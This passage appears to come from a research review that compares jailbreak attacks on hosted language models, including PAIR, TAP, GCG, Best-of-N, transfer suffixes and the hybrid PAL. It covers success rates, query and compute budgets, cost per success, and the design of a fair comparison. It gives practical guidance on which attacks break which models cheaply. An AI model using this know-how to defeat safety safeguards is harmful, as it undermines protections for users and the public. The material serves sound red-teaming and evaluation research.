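They collected 67 known techniques, such as giving the model a persona, inventing earlier turns of a conversation, or asking it to complete a document. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each combination then went through three rounds in each area:

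1. The program tried it on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the area. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

The "random search" in this study is closer to Best-of-N than to the random search that uses log probabilities, because each combination is a fresh draw.

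| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The study's two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, by contrast, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any model.

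Across the five areas on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's combinations did best in the same areas as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert didn't find new kinds of weakness. The expert made the attacks much stronger just by leaving out techniques that rarely helped.

As with the Claude models, a newer version was not always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

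#### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for the cyber area alone, calculated by the same method.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and pays for a full test, 103 requests in all, only if at least half of the eight worked. If s is the share of combinations that pass the quick test, then

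average queries per combination = 8 + 95s

With s at 10%, this is 17.5 queries instead of 103. The cost estimate multiplies the number of queries by the price per query and the number of combinations the attacker would have to try. It then corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of the same trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. The estimated cost is $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing on either model.

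The study can give only a lower bound on the attacker's cost for models for which it found no universal jailbreak. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The true share of working combinations is therefore probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would on average have to pay for at least a third of the whole test to find one.

This kind of bound depends on how much testing the researchers paid for as well as on the model. Timm and colleagues give the same figure, $14,200, for every model and area where they found nothing. They give it even for an attacker who skips the quick test and sends many more queries, which should cost more by their own formula. The figure seems to be a common ceiling, so we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

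#### What a count of zero leaves open

The test left out every attack that uses the target's replies to improve a prompt, including PAIR, TAP and BPJ. BPJ's search cost $330 against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can work better against the best-defended models but would cost too much to run on this scale. Kahn reported that a UK agency had broken GPT-5.6 that same month, so a system with no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard can still have some.

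The 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks. Three automated evaluators all had to approve a reply, and in a labelled sample they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If those error rates held everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose most of the sample to include similar numbers of accepted and rejected replies, which affects the error rates. But some attacks that worked on well over 75% of requests may still have fallen below the threshold.

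Timm and colleagues argue that these misses don't affect the comparison between models, but there is little evidence for this on the strongest models. On review, none of the 200 sampled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak, so the sample can't show how often the evaluators miss jailbreaks on those models.

The leaderboard's finding of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 is consistent with the AI4I study's 620 harmful replies, because the two measure different things. The leaderboard's first round tried each request with all 1,500 combinations, so Fable 5 could have answered many of the requests at least once, each time to a different prompt, and still had no universal jailbreak. The leaderboard also covers the areas that Anthropic guards most heavily, and Fable 5 disclosed very little on cybersecurity in the AI4I study too.

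### PAIR with 15 queries

PAIR's results on recent models from three companies come from *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026), which used PAIR as a baseline for its own attack. To bring PAIR's token use closer to that of the other attacks, He and Li cut it to three streams of five rounds, allowing 15 queries per request instead of the standard 90.

They used 50 requests from AdvBench, with two different judges, and 80 from HarmBench, with that benchmark's own classifier.

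| Target | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 65% |

The AdvBench columns are weak evidence about the newer models, so the zeros there may not reflect progress. In the last row, PAIR scored only 2% on GPT-4o, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues reported 78% on AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. Their version could send about four times as many queries, but that hardly explains a gap of 76 points. Something else about this set-up must have made PAIR weak on AdvBench.

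The HarmBench column is more useful. With the same budget, requests and judge, PAIR succeeded at most about half as often on the newer models as on GPT-4o. The differences among the three newer models are small enough to be due to chance.

A success rate of 24–34% with 15 queries is also substantial. It is several times the AI4I rates, even though the AI4I attacks could send more queries. Likely reasons for the gap are that the requests differed and that a single, more lenient judge scored the 15-query attacks.

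### What the developers report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include automated jailbreak tests. These tests are harder to compare than academic studies because each company designs its own.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with an attacker model that had no safeguards and could make up to 400 calls to the target. The attacker could see when a request had been blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It tried to carry out complete cyberattacks in a sealed test environment, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out of a network. A program checked whether each attack had worked, which avoids the problem of judges mistaking a willing reply for a useful one. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

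The security company Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Shade got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the 100 harmful ones, though the true rate for harmful questions could still be around 3%. If the questions were about cybersecurity, as their place in the system card suggests, these results agree well with TAP's 1.1% on that subject in the AI4I study.

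Human testers got somewhat further. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but in four sessions its testers obtained a working exploit by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. This took a lot of manual work, and each method was specific to its task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the model without its production safeguards. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. In the other, attackers converse with the model and adapt their strategy to its replies. The model passes a budget of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, including against attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

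OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If these tests resemble the fixed set in the system card, the comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because the prompts were chosen for being able to jailbreak its predecessors.

An attacker can try again after a refusal, so a 91.5% refusal rate does not imply an attack success rate of 8.5% within a budget. OpenAI's test with a growing budget is therefore more informative than a refusal rate for single prompts.

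GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% contrasts with its result on the leaderboard, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard tested the model through its API, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place. The prompts were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the model's resistance on the leaderboard came from classifiers and other protections outside the model.

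None of these tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Low success rates for automated attacks also don't show that a determined team would fail. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK team's work with leading developers, Davies reports that the team broke every frontier system it tested, although the newer ones took much more effort.

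### Why the rates are lower than in 2023 and 2024

TAP's success rate fell from 60% on Claude 3 Opus to 8.52% on Opus 4.8, but the drop reflects differences in at least the models, judges, query budgets and requests.

Hosted models have become harder to jailbreak. The best evidence is that PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 65% against GPT-4o to 24–34% when He and Li changed only the target model. They tested whole hosted systems, so the drop could reflect better refusal training, better filters, or both. Comparisons across years may understate the improvement, because attacker models have improved too. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to write TAP's prompts, while Franco used much newer Qwen models.

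Stricter judging lowers the success rate of some attacks more than others. It cut PAIR's rate on Opus 4.8 from about 49%, which resembles a result from 2023, to 7.66%, which is typical of 2026. It cut TAP's rate on the same model only from about 16% to 8.52%. Even under lenient judging, TAP's rate is far below its 60% on Claude 3 Opus, so most of that decline can't be due to stricter judging.

Smaller budgets probably explain some of the gap. TAP averaged 116 queries per request on Claude 3 Opus but could send at most 24 in the AI4I study. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on Claude Haiku 5.5, raising TAP's budget from 10 queries to 40 increased its success rate from 15% to 25%, a gain too small to close the gap.

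Best-of-N's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41% after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000. The AI4I attacks stopped at 96 queries or fewer, so their low success rates don't show how often an attacker making many more queries could succeed on the same models.

The choice of requests clearly affects the success rate, but its effect is the hardest to isolate. The same attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation and on none about exploit development. AdvBench consists mostly of plainly harmful instructions, while Franco's list also includes subjects such as medical, legal and financial advice, where a model can often give a helpful answer that no judge would call harmful. A different mix of subjects could therefore raise or lower the average even if the model stayed the same.

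Franco tested no older models, so nobody knows how they would have scored on these 7,826 requests with the same judges. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through the API in August 2026, and running it through the same tests would show how much of the decline is due to the models. Claude 3 Opus can no longer be tested this way because Anthropic retired it in January.

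## Do query-only attacks beat transfer at the same budget?

Transfer attacks use fewer queries to the target, while query-only attacks usually use less computation. Which is better depends on whether the attacker is limited by queries or computation, so any comparison must first define the budget.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

An ideal comparison would meet six conditions:

- Both attacks send the same number of queries to the target, and every reply counts, even one that the attacker throws away.
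- Both use the same total computation, including the search on a surrogate and all calls to an attacker model or a judge.
- Both cost the same amount of money.
- Both trigger the same number of blocked requests, because blocks are what get an account noticed.
- Both face the same harmful requests. If a search used some of them to build a universal suffix, the test needs different ones.
- One judge scores both. It sees the same number of replies from each attack and compares them with the original request, not with the attacker's rewording.

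No experiment can equalise queries, computation, money and blocks at once. If two attacks send the same number of queries but one also searches on a surrogate, that one probably uses more computation. A study therefore has to fix one of these quantities and report the others.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing attacks at a fixed number of queries to the target model. Every attack on a hosted model needs these queries, anyone can count them, and rate limits and account bans restrict how many an attacker can send. The paper reports calls to the attacker model separately rather than converting everything into a single number.

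Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to measure the budget as computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. This measure doesn't depend on hardware or prices, and it puts gradient steps and model calls on the same scale. But calculating it requires the target's parameter count, which outsiders usually don't know for a closed model.

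Studies also need to handle variants the same way for every attack, because many attacks come with several suffixes or several sets of instructions for the attacker model. Comparing the best of five suffixes with a single version of PAIR would give the suffixes an unfair advantage. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends reporting the success rate of every variant, the best and average rates, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

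### How many requests pay for a search

Suppose an attacker finds a universal suffix on a surrogate. The search costs S once, and after that the attacker sends one query per request. A refinement loop has no up-front cost but uses q queries per request on average, including the requests on which it fails. If S is the number of queries that the same money would buy, the costs for n requests are

transfer = S + n

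refinement loop = q × n

These are equal when

n = S / (q − 1)

With more requests than this, transfer is cheaper.

The formula assumes that both attacks succeed equally often, which is rarely true. If the suffix works on a share t of requests and the loop on a share r, the cost per success is (S + n) / (t × n) for transfer and q / r for the loop. These are equal when

n = S / (q × t / r − 1)

Transfer can match the loop on the same budget only if t is greater than r / q. If t is lower, transfer would produce fewer successes per query than the loop, even if finding the suffix used none of the budget.

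As an example with invented numbers, suppose the search takes 20 hours on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour, so it costs $40. Each query costs 2 cents, including the judge and any call to an attacker model, so S is 2,000 queries. The loop uses 20 queries per request.

If the two attacks were equally successful, transfer would break even after about 105 requests. If the loop succeeds on 60% of requests and the suffix on 15%, transfer breaks even after 500. If the suffix instead succeeds on only 2%, transfer never breaks even, because the suffix would need a success rate above 3%.

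The table shows how the winner changes with the unit when the suffix works 15% of the time.

| Measure | Transfer | Refinement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 requests | 15 | 60 |
| Target queries per success | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Failed queries per success | 5.7 | 32.3 |
| Cost per success, 100 requests | $2.80 | $0.67 |
| Cost per success, 1,000 requests | $0.40 | $0.67 |

Transfer looks better for an attacker who wants to limit queries or refusals. The loop looks better for an attacker with only 100 requests and little money, or for one who needs an answer to a particular request, because the suffix fails on 85% of requests.

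Two kinds of attack are exceptions. Some transfer attacks make a new suffix for every request, so they incur S each time instead of spreading it over many requests. And some query-only attacks need many queries up front. The BPJ search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, but its prefixes then worked on many questions. The break-even point therefore depends on whether an attack is reusable, which is a separate question from whether it used a surrogate.

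### CASCADE: equal budgets, but only within groups

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han tested query-only and transfer attacks on the same hosted models. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. They sorted 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries to the target model. As a baseline for each group, they sent the unmodified requests the same number of times.

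An attack with few variants could repeat each one more often. GCG had five suffixes and 15 queries, so each suffix got three tries. Two of the suffixes came from Zou and colleagues' published code, and Luo and Han made the other three, one on Vicuna 7B and two on Llama 2 7B. TAP had 80 queries and used Vicuna 13B as the attacker model and gpt-oss-20B as the judge guiding the search.

The table shows some of the results. AmpleGCG is a model that writes GCG-like suffixes for each request. In ReNeLLM, an attacker model rewords the request and places it inside another task.

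| Attack | Queries | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG suffixes | 15 | 16% | 5% |
| Unmodified requests | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | 87% | 12% |

TAP beat GCG by 36% to 15% on GPT-4o and by 17% to 2% on Claude, but it had more than five times as many queries. Extra attempts alone may not explain the gap, since raising the number of unmodified requests from 15 to 80 added only four percentage points on each model. A search that learns from replies should gain more than that from 65 extra queries, though, and Luo and Han don't report TAP's success rate after 15.

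Sending each of GCG's five suffixes 16 times, for a total of 80 queries, wouldn't make the comparison fair either. An attacker with that budget would make more suffixes on the surrogate, which uses no target queries.

It is fairer to compare the attacks with the baselines. On GPT-4o, TAP did 25 points better than repetition, a gap far too large to be due to chance. GCG's eight-point lead could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG succeeded less often than unmodified requests did, and TAP's eight-point lead could also be due to chance.

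#### Attacks that won with fewer queries

Results from different groups can still be informative if the attack with fewer queries also succeeds more often. One attack in *CASCADE* adds a fixed instruction that forbids the model's usual ways of refusing. With five queries, it succeeded on 38% of requests to GPT-4o and 8% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. It succeeded more often than GCG on both models with a third of GCG's queries, and about as often as TAP on GPT-4o with a sixteenth of TAP's.

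SequentialBreak, which hides the request in a series of other tasks, did better still. With 36 queries, its three fixed templates succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. TAP did much worse on both models with more than twice as many queries.

These attacks use no surrogate and learn nothing from the target's replies, so in these tests the best use of a small query budget was often an existing template. But researchers tried out their ideas on other models before publishing the templates that worked, and nobody counts those queries. They were part of another search, which the attacker has to do only once or someone else has already done.

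#### The replayed attack that reached 44%

One attack in the transfer group succeeded on 44% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4, far more than the GCG suffixes did. Luo and Han took a template and suffix from Andriushchenko and colleagues' published code and sent them unchanged 15 times per request.

This may not be a success for surrogates, because Luo and Han don't say which model produced the suffix they used, and it may not have come from an open-weight model. *CASCADE* lists the attack as "white-box transferable", but the original search needed only log probabilities, and the suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried on Claude came from GPT-4, a hosted model.

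The suffix may not matter much. In the original experiments, the template alone succeeded on 48% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *CASCADE* doesn't test the template without the suffix on Claude Sonnet 4, so it doesn't show how much the suffix contributes.

The same text did poorly on other models, scoring 9% on GPT-4o and 2% on Llama 2 7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on both by adapting the attack to each target, and replaying a finished prompt loses that advantage.

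*CASCADE* also provides little evidence about the newest models. In pilot runs, the attacks had almost no success against the leading closed models, so Luo and Han chose weaker ones, with reasoning switched off. They note that a provider may tighten its filters for an account with repeated violations, which would make later runs harder.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost of each attack from the size of the models and the length of the text. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so for N parameters and L tokens

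FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

Computing a gradient takes an extra backward pass through the model, which costs about twice as much. In this study, GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes at each step, so the costs per step are:

GCG step ≈ (128 + 3) × 2 × N × L + reply + judge

PAIR step ≈ reply + judge + attacker model

The 3 covers the gradient and some overhead. GCG takes a lot of compute because it runs the model on many candidates, even though it generates only one full reply per step.

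Each attack had up to ten steps per request. The template attack randomly picks one of eight known disguises at each step. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where one TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Attack | TFLOPs to reach 50%, HarmBench | TFLOPs to reach 50%, JailbreakBench | Success after ten steps, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 | 482.0 | 73% |
| PAIR | 38.9 | 48.3 | 97% |
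| Random templates | 22.8 | 23.2 | 94% |

GCG used about ten times as much computation as PAIR on both sets of requests. But GCG attacked Qwen2.5-7B directly, using its weights, so this was not a transfer attack. It also made a new suffix for every request, so none of that computation could be shared across requests. GCG ran for only ten steps here, but it normally takes hundreds.

The judge probably helped PAIR. It read the attacker model's latest prompt and the reply but not the original request, so it couldn't detect when PAIR had drifted off topic. In the paper's example, the original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught, but PAIR's tenth prompt asked how to download and share open-source software. The target model explained how, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak. GCG never rewords the request, so it can't gain from this kind of error.

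The absolute totals are also doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reportedly reads about 2,000 tokens per call, so each call would take 32 TFLOPs. Yet the reported total for the template attack to reach 50% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is supposed to include the judge, is 8.2 TFLOPs. The reported lengths may be in characters instead of tokens.

#### The transfer test and its surrogate

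To test transfer, Ehghaghi and colleagues treated Qwen3-8B as a closed model and sent it GCG suffixes made on another model in a smaller set of experiments. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more steps on the surrogate might not have helped.

The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate it used. The model description names Tulu3-8B-DPO, which has 8 billion parameters, but the results, captions and appendix all name Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is about a sixteenth of that size.

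The reported compute suggests that Qwen2.5-0.5B is the correct surrogate. The transferred attack gained an average of 0.49 percentage points of success per TFLOP, and its success rate never exceeded 15%, so the whole search used at most about 31 TFLOPs. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed 521.2 TFLOPs on Tulu3-8B-DPO but only 20.0 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The 15% is therefore a result for a very small surrogate that takes little compute to run. A larger one might do better, but the search would take more compute. The study also doesn't report how often Qwen3-8B answers the same requests without a suffix, so some of the successes may have little to do with the suffix.

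There are no PAIR results for Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell whether PAIR or transfer would have succeeded more often on that model. The closest evidence is from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, where PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests and GCG, with full access to the weights, succeeded on only 36%. Ten steps of GCG were evidently too few for this family, even when the attack didn't have to transfer.

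### Time, money and tokens

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a dissertation by one of PAIR's developers, reports that PAIR took 34 seconds on average to find a successful jailbreak and needed 366 MB of ordinary memory and about $0.03 in API charges. GCG needed specialised hardware and usually far more time and memory.

Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much longer GCG takes than PAIR. On one graphics processor, a run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours with GCG and 0.5 to 1 hour with PAIR, or about one to three minutes per request for GCG and 9 to 18 seconds for PAIR. These GCG runs used ten steps. With 500 steps, GCG would take about 50 times as long, or 45 minutes to two and a half hours per request.

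PAIR costs 3 cents per success, which would be hard for a transfer attack to beat. Even if sending the prompts were free, the $40 search in the illustrative example would need more than 1,300 successes to match that price.

But PAIR uses few tokens only when it succeeds quickly. He and Li ran it with three limits on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The token counts in the table are averages per request and include those used by the attacker model, the target and the judge.

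| Target | About 10,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens | 256,000–348,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 42% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | not run | 0% | 0% |

The runs in the last column used PAIR's standard setting of up to 90 queries. The runs in the first column stopped after about 10,000 tokens, which is enough for roughly two rounds, so the attacker model had almost no chance to revise its prompts after failed attempts.

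On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, PAIR's standard setting used almost 348,000 tokens per request without succeeding once, so a transferred prompt that worked even once would be more efficient in tokens per success. PAIR may still be useful against this model, because even the 15-query version did much better on HarmBench requests.

Counting only visible text underestimates how many tokens a query loop uses against a model that reasons before answering. For 15-query PAIR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, He and Li counted 64,618 tokens in the prompts and replies, but the API reported 95,635. Most of the difference was hidden reasoning, which added about 2,000 tokens to each call. A transfer attack that sends one prompt triggers this reasoning only once.

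### The size of the budget

Even when budgets are measured in the same unit, which attack does better can depend on the size of the budget. He et al. gave 11 attacks up to 100 queries to the target model per request and recorded how their success rates grew. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five queries, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N still trailed TAP after 100 queries, with 54.5% to TAP's 85.0%.

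ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.5% of requests to GPT-4o and needed fewer than four queries on average. It kept target queries low by calling its attacker model repeatedly to improve each prompt before sending it. PAIR made fewer calls to its attacker model and more to the target. No attack that used an attacker model needed the fewest calls to both models.

Like a transfer attack, ReNeLLM does more work in private in order to send fewer prompts, but it needs no surrogate to do so.

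#### A score that penalises extra queries

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a single score that takes the number of queries into account. They argue that each extra call gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of queries after the first and N is the maximum. The score for a whole test is the average over all requests.

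One study tested GCG with a limit of 250 steps, PAIR with a limit of 20, and a one-shot persuasion attack on three small open models. On Vicuna 7B, GCG's score fell from 54% to 45.3% and PAIR's fell from 17% to 13.6%. The persuasion attack stayed at about 16% because it sends only one query.

PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, the largest penalty the formula allows. Menon and Cheng suggest that this is because each iteration uses more resources. They also say PAIR always used all 20 iterations, so a simpler explanation is that they counted its whole budget on every request. GCG also ran to the end, but they counted only the steps up to the one that produced its best suffix.

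The penalty also depends on what fraction of its own budget each attack used. Twenty steps of PAIR therefore receive the same penalty as 250 steps of GCG, so readers can't tell from the scores which attack makes fewer queries.

This score and a count of FLOPs would give opposite results for transfer attacks. A transferred suffix that worked on the first try would keep its full score, even if the search on the surrogate had taken a month, because the target received only one query. A count of FLOPs would include the whole month of search.

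### Has anyone matched both routes on a current model?

None of these studies gives transfer and query-only attacks the same budget on a current hosted model. *Fair ASR* equalises the number of target queries but includes no attack that uses gradients from a surrogate. *Risk Under Pressure* measures both kinds of search in the same unit, but on different targets, all open models. *CASCADE* tests both on hosted models but gives them different numbers of queries.

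*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1, using the same requests and judge throughout. It excluded white-box attacks and gave each attack the budget from its original paper. The results do show that feedback from the target helps more on some models than on others. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many prompts. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from replies.

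Research on images has come closer to answering this question. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made small changes to pictures so that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would describe something that wasn't there. One version of the attack never queried the target while making the picture and succeeded up to 93% of the time, compared with up to 97% for a version that queried the target to find which parts of the picture mattered.

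Queries seem to add little here, but both versions used gradients from surrogates, so the study didn't test a query-only attack. The results also may not carry over to jailbreaks, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly but can change text only in whole tokens. Making a model misdescribe a picture is also different from making it give harmful help.

Results from separate papers allow a rough comparison on GPT-5. A query-only attack by He and colleagues, which combined rewording, random misspelling and a code-like format, succeeded on 85% of requests within 20 queries. Among transfer attacks that use readable text, Lian and colleagues' suffixes had a success rate of at most 18.67%. *ContextualJailbreak* reached 70%, but that figure covers only conversations that had already worked on the surrogate.

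The requests and judges differed, so these figures don't show whether readable transferred attacks work better than query-only ones. The evidence is much clearer for GCG suffixes, which have failed completely on GPT-5 and done no better than repetition on Claude Sonnet 4, where several query-only attacks did better. Query-only attacks are very likely to do better against recent hosted models unless the attacker can make almost no queries. It is still unclear whether they would also beat readable prompts that an attacker had refined on a good surrogate.

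### An experiment that would answer the question

The simplest test would be to run the same search on two models. Researchers would run TAP directly on a hosted model, with a limit of perhaps 100 queries per request. They would also run TAP on an open surrogate and send its 100 best prompts for each request to the hosted model without revising them. Both searches would use the same attacker model and judge. Only the source of the feedback would differ, so a difference in success would show how much searching on the real target helps.

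The surrogate version could run for much longer because its rounds use no target queries. The researchers would therefore need to test it twice, once with the same computation as the direct search and once with as much as they had available. If only the longer run did well, that would show that private computation can replace queries, but not that the two methods are equally efficient.

Three other sets of prompts would help explain the result. Sending the unmodified requests 100 times would measure the effect of repetition. Sending 100 first drafts from the attacker model would measure the effect of variety without feedback. Sending the requests with 100 different suffixes from a gradient search would test whether access to the weights adds anything beyond having a model to practise on. Repeating five suffixes, as in *CASCADE*, would waste most of the query budget.

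The test would need about 500 requests that none of the searches for universal attacks had used. With 100 requests, a result of 15% against 7% could easily be luck, but with 500 it almost certainly wouldn't be. The judge should read the original request and the reply without knowing which attack produced them, and people should check a sample from every attack. To keep the comparison fair, the judge should score every reply, not just the one an attack has picked as its best.

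For each query, the researchers would record whether it succeeded, how many tokens it used, what it cost and whether the model or a classifier blocked it. They would also log the hours spent on the surrogate. Readers could then compare the attacks at any budget and in any unit. The provider would have to exempt the researchers' accounts from bans, because otherwise the attack that triggered the most blocks would stop early.

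A direct search with a budget of one query gets no feedback before its only attempt, so prompts already refined on a surrogate should do at least as well. If feedback from the target helps more than refinement on another model, direct search will overtake transfer as the budget grows. An attacker could use the number of queries at which this happens to decide when to stop using a surrogate, and a provider could use it to estimate how many attempts it can allow before open weights stop mattering.

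## Does a surrogate help an attacker who can also query the target?

A hybrid attack does most of its searching on a surrogate and queries the target with only the most promising candidates. TriageFuzz, for example, uses a surrogate to find the phrases that trigger a refusal. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL, an older hybrid attack, alongside a nearly identical attack that has no surrogate, so their results give some idea of what the surrogate contributes.

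### How PAL divides the work

PAL adapts GCG to a target whose gradients the attacker can't compute. It uses the gradients of a surrogate, Vicuna 7B, and improves a suffix in repeated rounds:

1. The surrogate's gradients suggest replacement tokens, and the program draws 128 new versions of the suffix.
2. The program computes the loss of each version on the surrogate and keeps the 32 lowest.
3. It sends those 32 to the target and works out their loss there from the log probabilities.
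4. It adopts the version with the lowest loss on the target and starts the next round.

After step 4, the program can also train the surrogate on the target's replies, so that the two models behave more alike on prompts of this kind. This takes no extra queries.

Because of step 2, PAL has to test only a quarter of the candidates on the target model. Measuring the loss for each one could still take about 36 queries, because the target phrases were about 18 tokens long and finding the probability of an unlikely token took two queries, one of them with logit bias. At that rate, the attack would have reached a limit of 25,000 queries after 21 rounds. PAL therefore stops measuring a candidate once the target model's reply departs from the phrase, so most poor candidates use only one or two queries.

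### PAL with and without its surrogate

RAL, the version without a surrogate, keeps that shortcut but picks replacement tokens at random and sends every candidate to the target. Sitawarin and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama 2 7B, using 50 AdvBench requests and allowing each attack up to 25,000 queries per request. They treated the model as if it were behind OpenAI's API, and two of them read the replies to decide which were harmful.

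| | PAL, no surrogate training | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 48% | 26% |
| Reply opens with the exact target phrase | 38% | 10% |
| Average queries in a successful search | 10,700 | about 10,300 |
| Queries per success, counting failed searches | about 38,000 | about 81,000 |
| Cost per success, counting failed searches | about $5.40 | about $4.70 |

The paper gives the percentages and PAL's average. The other figures are estimates from its prices, and the last two rows assume that each failed search used all 25,000 queries.

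The gap of 11 requests out of 50 is probably not luck, and it is wider for the exact phrase that both attacks were searching for. The surrogate roughly halved the number of queries per success, but it doesn't seem to have saved money, because running Vicuna cost more than the queries did. For the price of one full PAL search, an attacker could have sent about 62,000 RAL queries, which might have turned some of RAL's failures into successes.

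This is the cleanest test of a surrogate's value in a hybrid attack, but it favours the surrogate because the version of Vicuna that PAL used is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and so closely related to the target. PAL may also have started with an advantage. The main text describes a starting suffix already optimised on the surrogate, while the appendix describes a row of exclamation marks.

The surrogate's gradients may not have been the most useful part. In a separate experiment with full access to Llama 2's weights, an improved version of GCG produced the target phrase for 94% of requests after 1,000 steps. When it chose token replacements at random instead of using gradients, the rate was still 78%. A surrogate's gradients are unlikely to be a better guide than the target's own, though they could matter more to an attacker limited to fewer tests.

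The loss on Vicuna was also a poor measure of the attack's progress. In runs against Llama 2 13B, it rose or levelled off while the loss on the target fell. Training the surrogate on the target's replies fixed this but didn't clearly make the attack more successful. With training, PAL's success rate fell from 48% to 42% on Llama 2 7B and rose by four to six points on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each change amounts to two or three requests.

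#### The missing test on a hosted model

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only hosted target, and Sitawarin and colleagues didn't report RAL's results on it. They skipped some combinations to limit the cost. The comparison with TAP, another attack, doesn't show how much of PAL's success came from the surrogate.

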